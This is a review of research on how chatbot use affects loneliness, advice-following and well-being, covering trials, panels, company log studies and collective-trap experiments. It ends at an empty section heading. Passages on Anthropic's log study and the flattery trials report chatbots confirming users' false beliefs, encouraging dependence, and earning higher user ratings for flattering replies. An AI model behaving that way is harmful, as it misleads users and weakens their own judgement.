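Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, gave 2,302 people in the UK a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had also given the control group advice, and 59.5% of them reported following it.

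These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The control group had a similar reason to say yes, so the difference of 16 percentage points is more informative than the 75.6% alone.

Following the advice did not bring a lasting advantage. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten measures of mood, health and well-being into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the control group, relative to where they had started (−0.15 to −0.03). This may be because talking about a problem was less pleasant than talking about gardening. At the follow-up, which about 95% of participants completed, they scored 0.02 points lower (−0.07 to 0.04).

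People who reported following the advice improved more than those who didn't. The difference was at least as large among people given advice about their hobbies, so it may not be evidence that the advice worked. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes in their lives are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is about.

The control group also helped show whether the conversations harmed a minority of participants. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group, including the control group, who had talked about hobbies, got noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression or anxiety. Without that comparison, the rate among advice-seekers might have looked alarming.

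Both groups talked with GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether GPT-4o's advice is better than a friend's or than no conversation. The researchers also blocked potentially harmful replies before participants could see them, and estimate that about 1% of participants would otherwise have received at least one.

### Chatbots as company

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results. In one of its experiments, described in the newspaper To Vima, about 1,100 people rated their loneliness from 1 to 100 each day for a week. Among those who talked daily with an AI companion, ratings fell by an average of 16 points.

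A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) found no such benefit on a more general measure of loneliness. According to UBC's *Texting a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues recruited 296 first-term students and assigned each a daily activity for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen first-year student, some texted "Sam", a chatbot designed to be a caring friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, 404 Media reports.

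Writing one sentence a day in a journal worked as well as talking to Sam, the chatbot. Without the journal group, the 2% drop could have been mistaken for a small benefit of talking to Sam. However, Sam improved students' negative moods more than the journal did, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners. Li suggests that students who texted a person benefited from being able to give support as well as receive it.

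The human partners had some other advantages. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that they met briefly in the laboratory before texting, and that a third exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can also invite someone to a party. Most participants weren't very lonely at the start, which left less room for improvement. The results might differ for housebound older people, who have fewer alternatives.

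*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. It found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between the groups. Replika users reported more desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

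This null result is much less informative than the one from Kirk and colleagues. With the 155 people who finished, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 or 0.2.

Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants whether the chatbot had helped or harmed their relationships. Those who saw it as more humanlike gave more positive answers, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. But they did not score significantly higher on a separate 18-item scale of social health. If a company asks users whether its product has improved their friendships, their answers may therefore reflect their view of the product more than any change in their friendships.

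In the largest trial, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that 12,365 people took part and that those assigned to AI tended to find their conversations pleasant. But they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

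Participants could use whichever AI tool they liked, which makes the trial more realistic than one with a specially built chatbot. But the control group had no daily task, so the trial can't separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of dwelling on one's personal life every day. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. Keeping a journal might do the same, and a third group that wrote about its feelings for 28 days would have helped to separate the two effects.

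### Giving up AI for two weeks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and practical questions. They assigned about half of them to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and the others to stop for one day.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference was 0.16. The published p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 and 0.03 to 0.30, which overlap so much that it isn't clear the effect grew. The 14-day group also reported more social support (0.10) and more frequent in-person contact (0.18). Effects on working time, emotional state and broader psychological well-being were not significant.

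Zhao and colleagues think AI displaces small everyday exchanges between people. During the ban, some participants asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. In written answers at the end, 41.5% of the 14-day group described better social interactions and 42.3% described little or no change.

The control group's one-day ban was meant to reduce demand effects, which occur when participants guess what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Without it, the people who gave up AI would have known that they were the ones expected to change. One day is short enough that the control group still used AI almost as normal. But people know whether they have gone without ChatGPT for one day or 14, so some demand effect could remain.

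Participants installed a Chrome extension that enforced the ban by blocking 36 AI services and checking their list of ChatGPT conversations, including those on other devices. The extension could not detect the use of other companies' apps on phones, so the team relied on participants to report it. Of the participants who finished, 81% in the 14-day group and 92% in the one-day group complied fully. Zhao and colleagues kept people who broke the ban in their original groups for the main analysis. This preserves the random assignment, but it probably makes the estimated effect smaller than the effect of actually giving up AI.

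Attrition, the loss of participants during a study, is a more serious problem. About 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day control group did not complete the final survey. The one-day ban was also supposed to prevent such a difference, but the 14-day group had more reason to stay because its members could earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 in the control group.

Unequal attrition can create or hide an effect. Suppose loneliness had fallen by half a standard deviation more among the extra 12% who left the control group than among those who stayed. Including them would lower the control group's average by about 0.07 and shrink the effect at the end of the ban from 0.10 to about 0.03. If those who left were instead getting lonelier, the true effect would be larger than 0.10.

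Zhao and colleagues used two statistical methods to account for participants who dropped out, and both gave similar estimates. The methods use what is known about these participants, such as their earlier answers, to estimate how they would have fared. They can't correct for something the team never measured, such as a new relationship that left a participant with no time for surveys.

The participants were also an unusual group, because the team screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and accepted only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This leaves out people who would find it very hard to stop, such as a programmer who needs AI to keep up at work or someone whose main company is a chatbot. Random assignment makes the two groups similar to each other but not representative of all ChatGPT users.

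### What 0.10 standard deviations means in practice

The loneliness scale used by Fang and colleagues has eight questions, each scored from 1 to 4, and the average score in that study had a standard deviation of 0.77. On that scale, this effect of 0.10 standard deviations would be 0.077 points on the average score, or about 0.6 points on the total of the eight answers. That is equivalent to six people in ten changing one answer by one step, for example from "sometimes" to "rarely", and everyone else changing none. Zhao and colleagues used a different version of the scale, so the steps would not be exactly the same.

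The effect would be hard to notice in any one person. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the 14-day group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the one-day group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the ban had no effect.

The same effect could matter more across a large population. Suppose 20% of people score above the cut-off for being lonely. If everyone's score fell by 0.10 standard deviations, about 17.3% would remain above it, or 27 fewer people in every thousand. That would be a worthwhile result for an inexpensive public health programme, though people who gave up AI would also lose the benefits of using it.

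The effect on some people could be much larger than this average. Zhao and colleagues found a larger drop among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but no relation between the drop and how much time people spent on it each day.

Another reason to be cautious about the exact figure is that the team recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 but found one about a third of that size. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, the results that reach statistical significance tend to be overestimates, so the true effect could well be smaller than 0.10.

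### Starting, changing and stopping

The French trial and the removal trial both suggest that people are less lonely with less AI, but they tested different changes. Fréget and colleagues studied the effect of adding a daily personal conversation with an AI, while Zhao and colleagues studied the effect on regular users of losing a tool they relied on mainly for practical tasks. A person could be harmed by adding the conversations and still gain nothing from losing the tool, or the reverse.

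Stopping AI use doesn't necessarily reverse the effects of starting. Someone who has asked ChatGPT for help for two years may have lost touch with the colleague they used to ask, and two weeks without AI might not restore that relationship. A temporary ban could also have benefits that a permanent one would not. People can put off tedious tasks for two weeks, and asking friends for help may be more enjoyable while it is a novelty.

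Trials that vary a chatbot's style are the most useful to developers, who can choose how warm or flattering to make a model but are unlikely to withdraw it. Participants also have less chance to guess what the researchers expect than in other designs, because they all use a chatbot and needn't know that other versions exist. However, these trials can't detect harms or benefits that all the versions share. If every version made people lonelier by the same amount, for example, the trial would find no difference.

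As AI spreads, it will become harder to find people who don't already use it, so Zhao and colleagues expect removal trials to become more important. Researchers will still be able to run trials in which people start using AI in a new way. In the French trial, for example, many participants may have used AI before, but few would have confided in it every day.

### Which outcomes changed

| Trial | Comparison | People and length | Changed | No significant change |
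|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text; personal, non-personal or free topics | 981, four weeks | None of the main outcomes | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering or neutral chatbot | 1,364 in the whole trial, three weeks | Social satisfaction lower (0.20) | Time with others, feeling understood by people, mood |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot | 2,028, four weeks | Attachment and desire for AI company higher | Emotional health, social health |
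| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice or hobby chat | 2,302, one conversation | Well-being lower immediately afterwards (0.09) | Well-being two to three weeks later |
| De Freitas and colleagues | AI companion or none | About 1,100, one week | Daily loneliness rating lower (16 points out of 100) | – |
| UBC | Chatbot or journal | 296, including a group with human partners; two weeks | Negative mood lower | Loneliness |
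| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 183, three weeks | Desire for company higher, temporarily | Loneliness, social health |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal AI conversation or usual life | 12,365, four weeks | Loneliness, depressive feelings and isolation higher; life satisfaction lower | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | 625, two weeks | Loneliness lower (0.10); social support (0.10) and contact in person (0.18) higher | Emotional state, broader well-being, working time |

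Some of the apparent conflict comes from how loneliness was measured. People who rate their loneliness today may be thinking about a pleasant conversation they just had. The UCLA scale, which the UBC team used, includes questions about things like lacking companionship, and a chat with Sam does little to change the answers. Similarly, warmer versions in the Kirk trial improved mood immediately after conversations but not emotional health at the end of the month.

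Outcomes closely connected to the chatbot also tend to change more than those that depend on the rest of a person's life. In the Kirk trial, warmth moved people's view of the AI by 14 points on a 100-point scale from tool to friend. Depression and anxiety also depend on work, money, health and family, and a few minutes a day with a chatbot (an average of 5.3 in the Fang trial) may be too little to affect them.

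It is harder to explain why giving up AI reduced loneliness without improving mood or broader well-being. Perhaps people enjoyed the extra company but were annoyed at losing a useful tool, and the two effects cancelled out. Or mood and well-being may have improved, but the trial was too small to detect it. At the follow-up, emotional state had improved by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations, and the p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.22. That interval includes both zero and an improvement as large as the fall in loneliness.

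The result for loneliness could instead be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues planned separate tests for loneliness and emotional state, and did not lower the usual significance threshold of 0.05 to account for running both. If they had divided it equally between the two tests, the loneliness result (p = 0.028) would have narrowly missed the new threshold of 0.025. The result at follow-up was still significant after a correction for multiple tests, which makes chance less likely, but only 442 of the 625 participants were left by then.

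Participants in these trials had to follow their assigned routine for four weeks at most. Friendships can take much longer than that to fade, and so can the novelty of a chatbot. Several trials also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

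## Long-term panels and records of real use

Effects that take longer than a month to appear are hard to study by experiment, so researchers mostly observe how people choose to use AI. Some run panels, in which the same people answer the same questions several times over months or years. Panels record how people feel, but usually rely on their memory of how much they used a chatbot. Other researchers analyse the conversation logs that AI companies keep. These don't depend on memory, but they rarely show what happened to the person afterwards. Because people in both kinds of study decide how much to use AI, it is harder to tell what AI has caused than in a randomised trial.

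### A year of chatbot use and loneliness

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Participants reported how often in the previous four months they had used chatbots socially, such as for company or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some social use, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

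People whose social use of chatbots increased tended to feel more isolated four months later, and people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. Folk told 404 Media that the two effects were small and about the same size.

The results differed on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a change in connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is part of a more stable self-image, which a chatbot wouldn't be expected to change. The isolation result could also be a fluke, since it comes from a single question, and answers to one question are usually noisier than scores on a longer scale. The two results may also be closer than they look, because similar estimates can fall on opposite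 sides of the threshold for significance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

### Comparing people with themselves

From a single survey, researchers can only compare different people, and those who confide in chatbots may be lonelier for reasons other than chatbot use, such as living alone or working nights. Repeated surveys let researchers compare each person with their own average.

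Take a woman who usually rates her isolation at 6 out of 10 and talks to a chatbot for company twice a week. In April she reports talking to it five times a week, and in August she rates her isolation at 7. Her use was three above her own average, and her isolation was then one above it. It doesn't matter that her neighbour never uses a chatbot and always answers 2. A simple model of this kind, fitted to everybody's answers at once, is:

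isolation next time − own average = a × (isolation now − own average) + b × (chatbot use now − own average) + everything else

The main number is b, which estimates how much more isolated than usual people become after a period of unusually heavy use. The term with a accounts for the fact that someone who is more isolated than usual in spring may still be so in summer, whether or not they use a chatbot. Researchers can then swap isolation and chatbot use in the model to estimate how isolation affects later use.

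Anything about a person that stays the same all year cancels out, even if nobody measured it, but things that change do not. If the woman lost her job in March, that could explain both the extra chatbot use in April and the isolation in August, but the isolation would appear in the model as an effect of the chatbot use. Folk and Dunn therefore asked about events such as moving house, breaking up with a partner and having a child. Break-ups tended to precede a fall in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the results. But no list of events is complete, and Folk cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral" because other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more likely to use chatbots.

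The time between surveys also affects what researchers can detect. If a chatbot affects someone's mood for a week, surveys four months apart will mostly miss the effect. If loneliness leads someone to start using a chatbot within days, the loneliness and the chatbot use will show up in the same survey, and researchers can't tell which came first.

Other panels have produced different results. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. When the researchers compared different people at one time, those who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice more were lonelier and, through that loneliness, had lower well-being. The researchers did not find this link when they looked at changes over the six months. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*,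 students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second of three surveys were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which predicted more loneliness. That study measured how supported students felt, so a student who used a chatbot every night but found it useless would have scored low.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied people who use AI much more socially. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, mentors or romantic partners, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives −0.02,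 so the reduced time with others would lower well-being by only about 0.02 standard deviations for someone one standard deviation more engaged than average.

Even that small effect may have the opposite causal direction, because Zhang and colleagues took all three measurements at the second survey. People who had become unhappy might have withdrawn from their friends and then turned to a chatbot. Engagement at the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. The team also lost 63% of its participants, and only 979 of Folk and Dunn's 2,149 completed all four surveys, so dropout may have distorted the results of both studies.

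### What companies find in their logs

Research that Zhao and colleagues cite found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships or personal reflection. Researchers need a very large number of these conversations to study them in detail, and AI companies have that many.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They wrote 25 classifiers, each a question for a language model to answer, such as whether the chatbot used a pet name for the user. Five broad classifiers checked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, dependence or problematic use. The other 20 ran only on conversations that a relevant broad classifier had flagged.

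Phang and colleagues focused on about 6,000 people who used ChatGPT's voice mode very heavily and wrote or spoke mostly in English. Even in this group, most people triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would have hidden this minority. Over time, most of these heavy users' rates stayed level or fell, but a small group's rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused the rise.

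About 400 people answered a survey and also had their conversations classified. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect what they are meant to.

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for the whole of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to signs of distress and unhealthy attachment, had mental health experts review them, and used them to estimate how common these signs are:

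| Possible signs of | Users in a given week (%) | Messages (%) | People per billion weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 | 0.01 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 | 0.03 | 1.5 million |

The figure for messages about suicide is broader than the one for users because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up.

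None of these figures shows that ChatGPT caused the distress. People also have suicidal thoughts without using chatbots, and some may turn to ChatGPT because they are already in crisis. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know how common these signs would be among the same people if they didn't use it.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for conversations that might weaken users' own judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for three risks:

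- Reality distortion, as when Claude confirms a user's belief that the government is persecuting them.
- Value judgement distortion, as when a user relies on Claude to decide whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion, as when a user has Claude write every message to a partner and sends them unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues call these ratings "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user really values or does next. Reality distortion was the risk most often rated as having severe potential, in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three risks, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

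They also looked for evidence that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

### How users rated the conversations

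Of these three analyses, only Anthropic's compares the classifications with ratings users gave at the time. Phang and colleagues surveyed people about ChatGPT in general, and OpenAI's post includes no ratings.

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because they were grateful for what they took to be an insight. Ratings were much lower when users had acted against their values, since the classifier often identified these cases by the regret users expressed.

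Cheng and colleagues found the same problem in their experiments on flattery, but here people started the conversations for their own reasons. The evidence here is weaker in that replies weren't randomly assigned, as they were in the experiments, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them. People who rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

That last point makes trends hard to interpret. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have got worse, or users may have begun to confide in it more. Claude may also have made fewer coding mistakes, so that fewer people clicked thumbs-down on its code and personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

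### Estimating rare harms

If 0.15% of a billion weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, that is 1.5 million people a week. The total over a year could be anywhere from 1.5 million, if the same people showed these signs every week, to 78 million, if they were different people each week. We can't tell from OpenAI's weekly figures which is closer to the truth.

Small classification errors can also change the estimate a great deal. Let p be the true share of users with a problem, r the share of them that the classifier flags (its recall), and f the share of all other users that it flags by mistake. Then:

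share flagged = r × p + f × (1 − p)

which can be rearranged to give the true share:

p = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a classifier flags 0.15% of a billion users, or 1.5 million people. If it catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, the true share is p = (0.0015 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001) ≈ 0.00063, or about 630,000 people, and about a million of the people flagged don't have the problem. If it instead catches half of the real cases and never raises a false alarm, the true number is 3 million. The true numbers behind the same published rate could therefore differ almost fivefold.

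Correcting for these errors requires a very precise estimate of f. If f were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the first answer would double to 1.25 million. But in a test on 10,000 unaffected users, the classifier would wrongly flag about five people at the lower rate and ten at the higher one, and chance could easily produce that difference. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect enough real cases, and that small differences in measurement can significantly change its figures. It doesn't give its system's recall or false-positive rate, or say whether it corrected for them.

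Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers with human labels. The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations that showed any moderate or severe problem, and more than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the human rating. The second test is lenient because, on a four-level scale, a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human rating in all but the severe cases, which matter most here.

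The narrow confidence intervals in such studies can also mislead. The published interval for false beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, covers only the uncertainty from sampling conversations. Classification errors could move the estimate far outside that range. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice often don't come back to say so. That is plausible, but it assumes that the real cases the classifier misses outnumber its false positives.

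Classifiers are also more likely to wrongly flag people who use a chatbot a lot. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations, someone who has one conversation a week has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged that week, but someone who has 30 has a chance of about 3%. Heavy users would look more troubled even if they weren't. Phang and colleagues avoided this by calculating the share of each person's conversations that triggered a classifier. They warn that long conversations are also more likely to be wrongly flagged when a classifier checks every message.

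### Who can see the data

The companies that published these log studies also make the chatbots. They had outside collaborators, but a company still decides which harms to look for, how to define them and whether to publish the results. In the post that gave its figures, OpenAI also reported that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards, but not how many such responses users still receive. Clinicians who judged whether particular responses were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even an independent panel might have reached somewhat different results.

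The companies have good reason not to share their logs. People tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts, affairs and illnesses, and a detailed account of someone's life can identify them even without a name. Anthropic's researchers therefore worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations, and OpenAI's researchers kept only the classifiers' outputs.

These protections make the research less reliable. The easiest way to find out how many alarms are false is to have people read a thousand flagged conversations, which the privacy rules are meant to prevent. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a user who relied on Claude in March was relying on it more by June. And because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, they had to study trends in rated conversations instead, and those trends are harder to interpret.

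Independent researchers could learn more without reading private messages if they wrote a classifier, had the company run it, and received only the totals. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published classifier prompts, so other companies could already apply the same definitions to their own chatbots. A company could still choose a sample of conversations that made it look good, so an auditor would have to check how the company drew the sample.

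Users can also give researchers their conversations directly. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) describes a Stanford study that combined survey answers from 1,131 Character.AI users with nearly 465,000 messages from donated chats. The findings suggest that AI companionship may reinforce loneliness among people with small social networks. Donation gives users control and doesn't require the company's permission, but people may withhold their most embarrassing conversations, which could be the ones researchers most need to see.

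Panels and logs would be more informative together. Phang and colleagues linked 400 users' survey answers to their conversations, but surveyed each person only once. If consenting users answered the same questions every few months, researchers could see whether those whose conversations showed increasing dependence also became lonelier, and which change came first.

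## Studies of groups and communities

A trial can run for years and still give the wrong answer about a community if it compares users with non-users who live or work together. Suppose that using an AI tool raises a person's life satisfaction by 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose also that everybody, user or not, loses 0.5 points multiplied by the share of people who use the tool, perhaps because users stop turning up to clubs or answering other people's questions. Then:

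change for a user = 0.3 − 0.5 × share using the tool

change for a non-user = −0.5 × share using the tool

Researchers give the tool to a random half of the pupils in a school. Life satisfaction rises by 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05 points among the users and falls by 0.25 among the others, so the estimated benefit, the difference between the two groups, is 0.3. But the school's average has fallen by 0.1. If this result leads the head teacher to give everyone the tool, each pupil's life satisfaction will be 0.2 points lower than when nobody had it (0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2).

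The random assignment worked properly, but comparing the two groups cancels out anything that affects both equally, which here includes the harm. Adding more pupils would only make the estimate of 0.3 more precise. If the spillover were good instead, with users helping their classmates, the same comparison would understate the benefit.

Trials that recruit a few hundred people from all over a country barely change how many people around each participant use AI. Zhao and colleagues, for example, took AI away from individuals whose friends and coworkers mostly kept it, so their result can't show what would happen if a whole office or town gave it up.

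### Randomising whole groups

Researchers can measure the missing effect by randomly assigning whole schools, teams or villages. With the numbers above, the changes in life satisfaction would be:

| Share of pupils using the tool | Users | Non-users | School average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | +0.05 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| 100% | −0.20 | – | −0.20 |

Pupils are 0.2 points worse off in schools where everyone uses the tool than in schools where nobody does, which is the figure an education ministry needs. Schools where half the pupils use the tool help to explain this result. Their non-users are 0.25 points worse off than pupils in schools without the tool. Because these pupils don't use the tool, the difference is entirely a spillover from those who do.

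The drawback is a large loss of statistical power. Pupils at the same school share teachers, friends and a neighbourhood, so their answers resemble one another and each extra pupil adds less information than a stranger would. If ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools, and m is the number of pupils surveyed in each, researchers have to multiply their sample by:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

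Suppose life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, ρ is 0.05 and each school has 100 pupils. A trial that randomises individual pupils needs about 1,400 pupils to have an 80% chance of detecting the misleading benefit of 0.3. Detecting the true effect of −0.2 would take about 3,140 unrelated pupils. But a trial that randomises whole schools has a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so it needs about 18,700 pupils in 187 schools. Surveying more pupils in fewer schools wouldn't solve this, because 40 schools, however large, can't provide more information than 40 / 0.05 = 800 unrelated pupils. Surveying the schools beforehand helps, because researchers can then allow for differences that already existed.

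It is also hard to keep AI out of the comparison schools, since pupils have phones. If 60% of pupils in those schools use AI, and 90% do in the schools that supply it, the expected difference shrinks from −0.2 to −0.06. Detecting the smaller difference would take about 11 times as many schools, or more than 2,000.

The groups must also be large enough to contain the spillovers. Randomising schools would capture effects among classmates but not among job applicants, who compete with people from other schools. To study job applicants, researchers would have to randomise whole local labour markets.

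### Collective traps

In the school example, each pupil is always 0.3 points better off using the tool, whatever the others do. Everybody therefore uses it, and everybody ends up worse off than if nobody did. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern on social media. They distinguish two values that a product can have for someone who uses it:

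value of using it = well-being as a user − well-being as a non-user while others use it

value of its existence = well-being as a user − well-being if nobody used it

When every pupil uses the tool, using it is worth −0.2 − (−0.5) = +0.3, and its existence is worth −0.2 − 0 = −0.2. Economists usually measure only the value of using a product, by asking people how much money they would want in return for giving it up.

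In 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much students would want if the researchers also offered other participants at their university money to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or want to be paid, to have all participants at their university, including themselves, deactivate together. The answers had consequences, because the researchers would pay some students to deactivate at a randomly drawn price, and promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of a university's students.

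| Average value of four weeks' access to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Others keep using it | $55 | $47 |
| Other participants also get an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with all participants leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |

By the usual measure, TikTok is worth $55 a month to the average user, but that user would pay $24 to give it up if everyone else on campus did too. Together these amounts come to $79, which is roughly what the average user loses by being the only person without TikTok, compared with being on a campus where nobody has it. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the team's policy brief, reports that 83% of students who didn't use TikTok would also pay something to remove it from campus. Users who stayed on a platform they wished didn't exist most often gave fear of missing out as their reason.

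Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether these students simply dislike technology companies or other people's screen time by running the same experiment with navigation apps, which people can use or ignore with little effect on others. Students valued the existence of these apps, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. Some students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen. Those asked about Instagram put the chance at about 45% on average, but those who thought it more likely were even keener to be rid of the platform.

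Selection bias is harder to rule out. Only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study, so the sample probably lacks people who would never consider leaving the platform. The change of sign therefore matters more than the exact dollar amounts, though the Instagram average is close enough to zero that a different sample might have reversed its sign.

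Asking people whether they would prefer a world without the product is much cheaper, but it gives different answers. About 60% of TikTok users would pay for a mass deactivation, while 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, 46% would pay and 57% preferred a world without it. The payment question covered four weeks on a campus, and the preference question covered the whole world. But since the preference question gave a lower figure for TikTok and a higher one for Instagram, researchers can't correct for the difference with a simple rule.

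### Parents who buy AI and would ban it

In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar trap in AI. They asked 1,992 parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. Each parent named a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers then gave some parents, chosen at random, either the subscription or money, depending on the price they had named for the situation closest to reality.

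Parents offered about $1.83 more for every 10-percentage-point increase in AI use among other teenagers, so their offers rose by more than 60% between the lowest and highest levels of use. The researchers also told a random half of the parents about an experiment in which students who had used AI scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when tested without it. In the main experiment, hearing this made parents much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills but did not change what they would pay. It did raise the share who would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, from 44% to 57%.

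A parent can buy the subscription and support a ban for the same reason. If other children's grades are rising with AI, a child without it falls behind, and a ban would remove that pressure. Another explanation is that parents take other people's use as a sign that AI is good. In a further experiment, the team told some parents that 40% of teenagers in their state used AI and others that 80% did. The higher figure didn't significantly raise parents' opinion of the product or lower their support for a ban, which suggests that pressure matters more than learning from others.

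This is good evidence that other people's use increases demand for AI, but weaker evidence that AI in education is a trap. Parents answered the question about a ban with no money at stake, and the social media results show how far such answers can differ from what people would pay. Without the news about test scores, most parents did not want a ban. The study also excluded the half of people screened who failed a question about how the pricing worked, so the parents in the sample may be unusually careful thinkers. Researchers could settle the matter by asking parents what they would pay for a whole school year group to have AI, or to go without it.

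### Shared knowledge after ChatGPT

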